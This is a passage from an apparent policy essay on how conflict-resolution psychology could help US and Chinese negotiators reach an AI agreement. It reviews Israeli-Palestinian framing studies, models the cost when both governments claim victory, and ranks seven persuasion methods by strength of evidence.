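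Ordinary incentives should work for most of an AI agreement, since hardly anyone would regard a term such as a 72-hour deadline as sacred. They are more likely to fail on questions of sovereignty and equal status. If some Chinese officials consider foreign inspectors an affront to sovereignty, offering computer chips in return could insult them. An American statement that China has every right to develop advanced AI might do more good. A mediator could ask each side privately whether any benefit would justify giving way on an issue, although a government may call an issue sacred just to win larger concessions.

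Gestures can also affect the side that makes them. J-Wire's *When helping hurts* (2025) reports research from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on members of dominant groups who learned of humanitarian aid efforts. They felt that they had already done enough, which eased the pressure for political compromise. US officials could similarly come to see a friendly statement as their full contribution.

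### Lessons from history and warnings of loss

Advocates of AI agreements often cite Reagan and Gorbachev. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar et al., 2025) tested this kind of argument in four experiments with Jewish Israelis. In the first, 178 students watched a three-minute film about either the Northern Ireland peace process or tourism in Belfast.

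Across the experiments, people who learned about the peace process generally saw conflicts as easier to change and their own conflict as less unusual, but they did not become more hopeful, and their support for compromise did not rise consistently. Announcing the comparison with Israel at the start was ineffective. The effects were often stronger on the left and in the centre than on the right, so a lecture on Cold War arms control may have the least effect on the officials most opposed to an agreement.

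A warning about losses has worked better. In *Changing Minds in Times of War*, Ushomirsky, Aldar and colleagues (2026) tested seven short social media messages on 1,237 Jewish Israelis during the January 2025 ceasefire in Gaza. Only a message about what Israel could lose by continuing the war raised support for ending it across the whole sample. Another message, which grouped Israelis by their attitudes to the war instead of their politics, worked mainly among left-wing participants. A similar briefing on AI would describe what each country could lose if a dangerous model spread for three days before anyone called the other side.

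### When one side's victory is the other's defeat

A government can also win support by presenting an agreement as a victory. *Topology of a Gordian Knot* (Assouline and Trager, 2015) reports an October 2014 survey of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a plan to divide Jerusalem, including sovereignty over the holy site that Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif and Jews call the Temple Mount. Respondents' approval was 48% when told that Palestinian leaders had forced Israel to accept divided sovereignty, and 24% when told that Palestinian leaders had conceded it.

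The terms were identical, and changing the wording made more difference than improving the outcome. An offer of full Palestinian sovereignty over the site did not win significantly more approval than an offer of shared sovereignty. Assouline and Trager estimate that judgements of fairness explain 71% of the framing effect, with a plausible range of 34% to 100%. A serious weakness of the survey is that only 384 of the 1,054 people interviewers approached answered the questions and showed that they had listened to the plan.

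Their later experiment, *Concessions for Concession's Sake* (2021), used a representative sample of Jewish Israelis. Here the framing mattered only if the researchers first made participants indignant by reminding them of Palestinian leaders who celebrated attacks on Israeli civilians.

Both publics can hear the same speech, so a Palestinian leader who tells Palestinian voters that Israel gave in also tells Israelis that they lost. Assouline and Trager conclude that there may be no version of a settlement that both publics prefer to continued conflict, even if its terms could satisfy both.

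Suppose a neutral announcement of an AI agreement would win 40% approval in each country. Suppose also that if one government claimed victory, approval would rise 8 points at home, to 48%, and fall 16 points in the other country, to 24%. The 48% and 24% match the figures in the Palestinian survey.

| Announcements | American approval | Chinese approval |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 40% | 40% |
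| Only Washington claims victory | 48% | 24% |
| Only Beijing claims victory | 24% | 48% |
| Both claim victory | 32% | 32% |

Each government gains 8 points by boasting, whatever the other does, but if both boast, both do worse than if neither had. Boasting would be harmless only if it stayed within each country. If only a quarter of each public heard the rival's claim, the penalty would be 4 points and both governments would reach 44%. Censorship might keep an American boast from many Chinese citizens, but Chinese officials would certainly hear it.

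The two governments mostly avoided claiming victory in September. Trump called the summit a success "for both China and the US" (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Beijing described the AI Dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing the technology (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The closest either side came to claiming victory was the White House's statement that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence".

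A more demanding agreement will need more careful preparation. The governments could write the core of the announcement together and agree not to make certain claims, such as having "forced" the other to accept inspections. Each could then add domestic benefits that take nothing from the other. Washington might promise earlier warnings for American hospitals, and Beijing might do the same for the Chinese power grid. Both should also mention their own concessions, because Israelis in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* valued a compromise less when the other side had accepted it. If indignation drives the demand for a rival's defeat, the weeks after a public accusation of theft are a poor time to announce an agreement.

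Endorsements from trusted figures can also raise approval without humiliating anyone. In the Palestinian survey, approval rose from 24% to 36% when participants heard that two senior clerics would accept the plan. A hawkish senator or a retired Chinese general might do the same for an AI agreement, if either were willing to risk endorsing it. Assouline and Trager mention a sheikh who argued for a Jewish right to pray at the holy site, soon withdrew the argument, and was then reportedly arrested in Jordan.

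### What would work with a few dozen negotiators

Billboards and victory speeches are meant for the general public. Negotiators have read the terms and know which side gave way, and they would probably take an absurd version of their own views as mockery. Bilingual texts and short briefings suit a small group of negotiators much better.

A briefing on naive realism should come from an official's own side, since a lecture on bias from the other delegation would sound like an accusation. An exercise should follow immediately, or officials may apply the lesson only to their opponents. For example, each official could write down which of the mediator's twelve test cases they expect the other delegation to call serious, and then see that delegation's actual answers. Officials who had exaggerated the disagreement, as the students in the research on false polarisation did, would find out right away.

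Officials could also state the other side's case aloud until the other side accepts the summary. An American official might have to explain why China considers the misidentified cargo ship an AI incident, and a Chinese official might have to explain why the United States wants to keep military errors out of the channel. It is important that the other side corrects the summary, because just imagining a rival's point of view has sometimes made Americans and Chinese more hawkish. There is no direct evidence yet that this exercise makes officials more receptive to an offer, but it takes only an afternoon.

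The table ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 7.

| Method | Strength of evidence | Ease of use with negotiators | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals in the reader's language | 1 | 1 | May matter less to fluent officials |
| Symbolic concessions | 2 | 6 | Help only where an issue is sacred |
| Avoiding victory claims | 3 | 4 | Each government is tempted to boast |
| Paradoxical thinking | 4 | 7 | Can backfire, and needs a messenger from one's own side |
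| Teaching about naive realism | 5 | 2 | Changed openness among hawks, not approval of offers |
| Warnings of loss | 6 | 3 | One experiment, on ending a war |
| Lessons from resolved conflicts | 7 | 5 | Little effect on support for compromise |

Language ranks first because three experiments agree, one of them preregistered, and all three measured reactions to an actual proposal. Studies of symbolic concessions have larger samples, but the method applies to fewer issues. Paradoxical thinking has the longest-lasting results, but it ranks below framing because it has sometimes failed. The order of the lower-ranked methods is less certain. The psychologist Eran Halperin co-authored the research on naive realism, paradoxical thinking, Northern Ireland and warnings of loss, so independent teams need to test those findings in other conflicts.

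These methods can raise an offer's rating without making the rating more accurate. Israelis who read the security plan in Hebrew liked it more than those who read it in English, but the experiments cannot show which group judged it more accurately. A method that increases sympathy could also help a rival get a bad offer accepted. Both delegations should therefore use the same methods at the same time, and have their lawyers and engineers check the terms separately.
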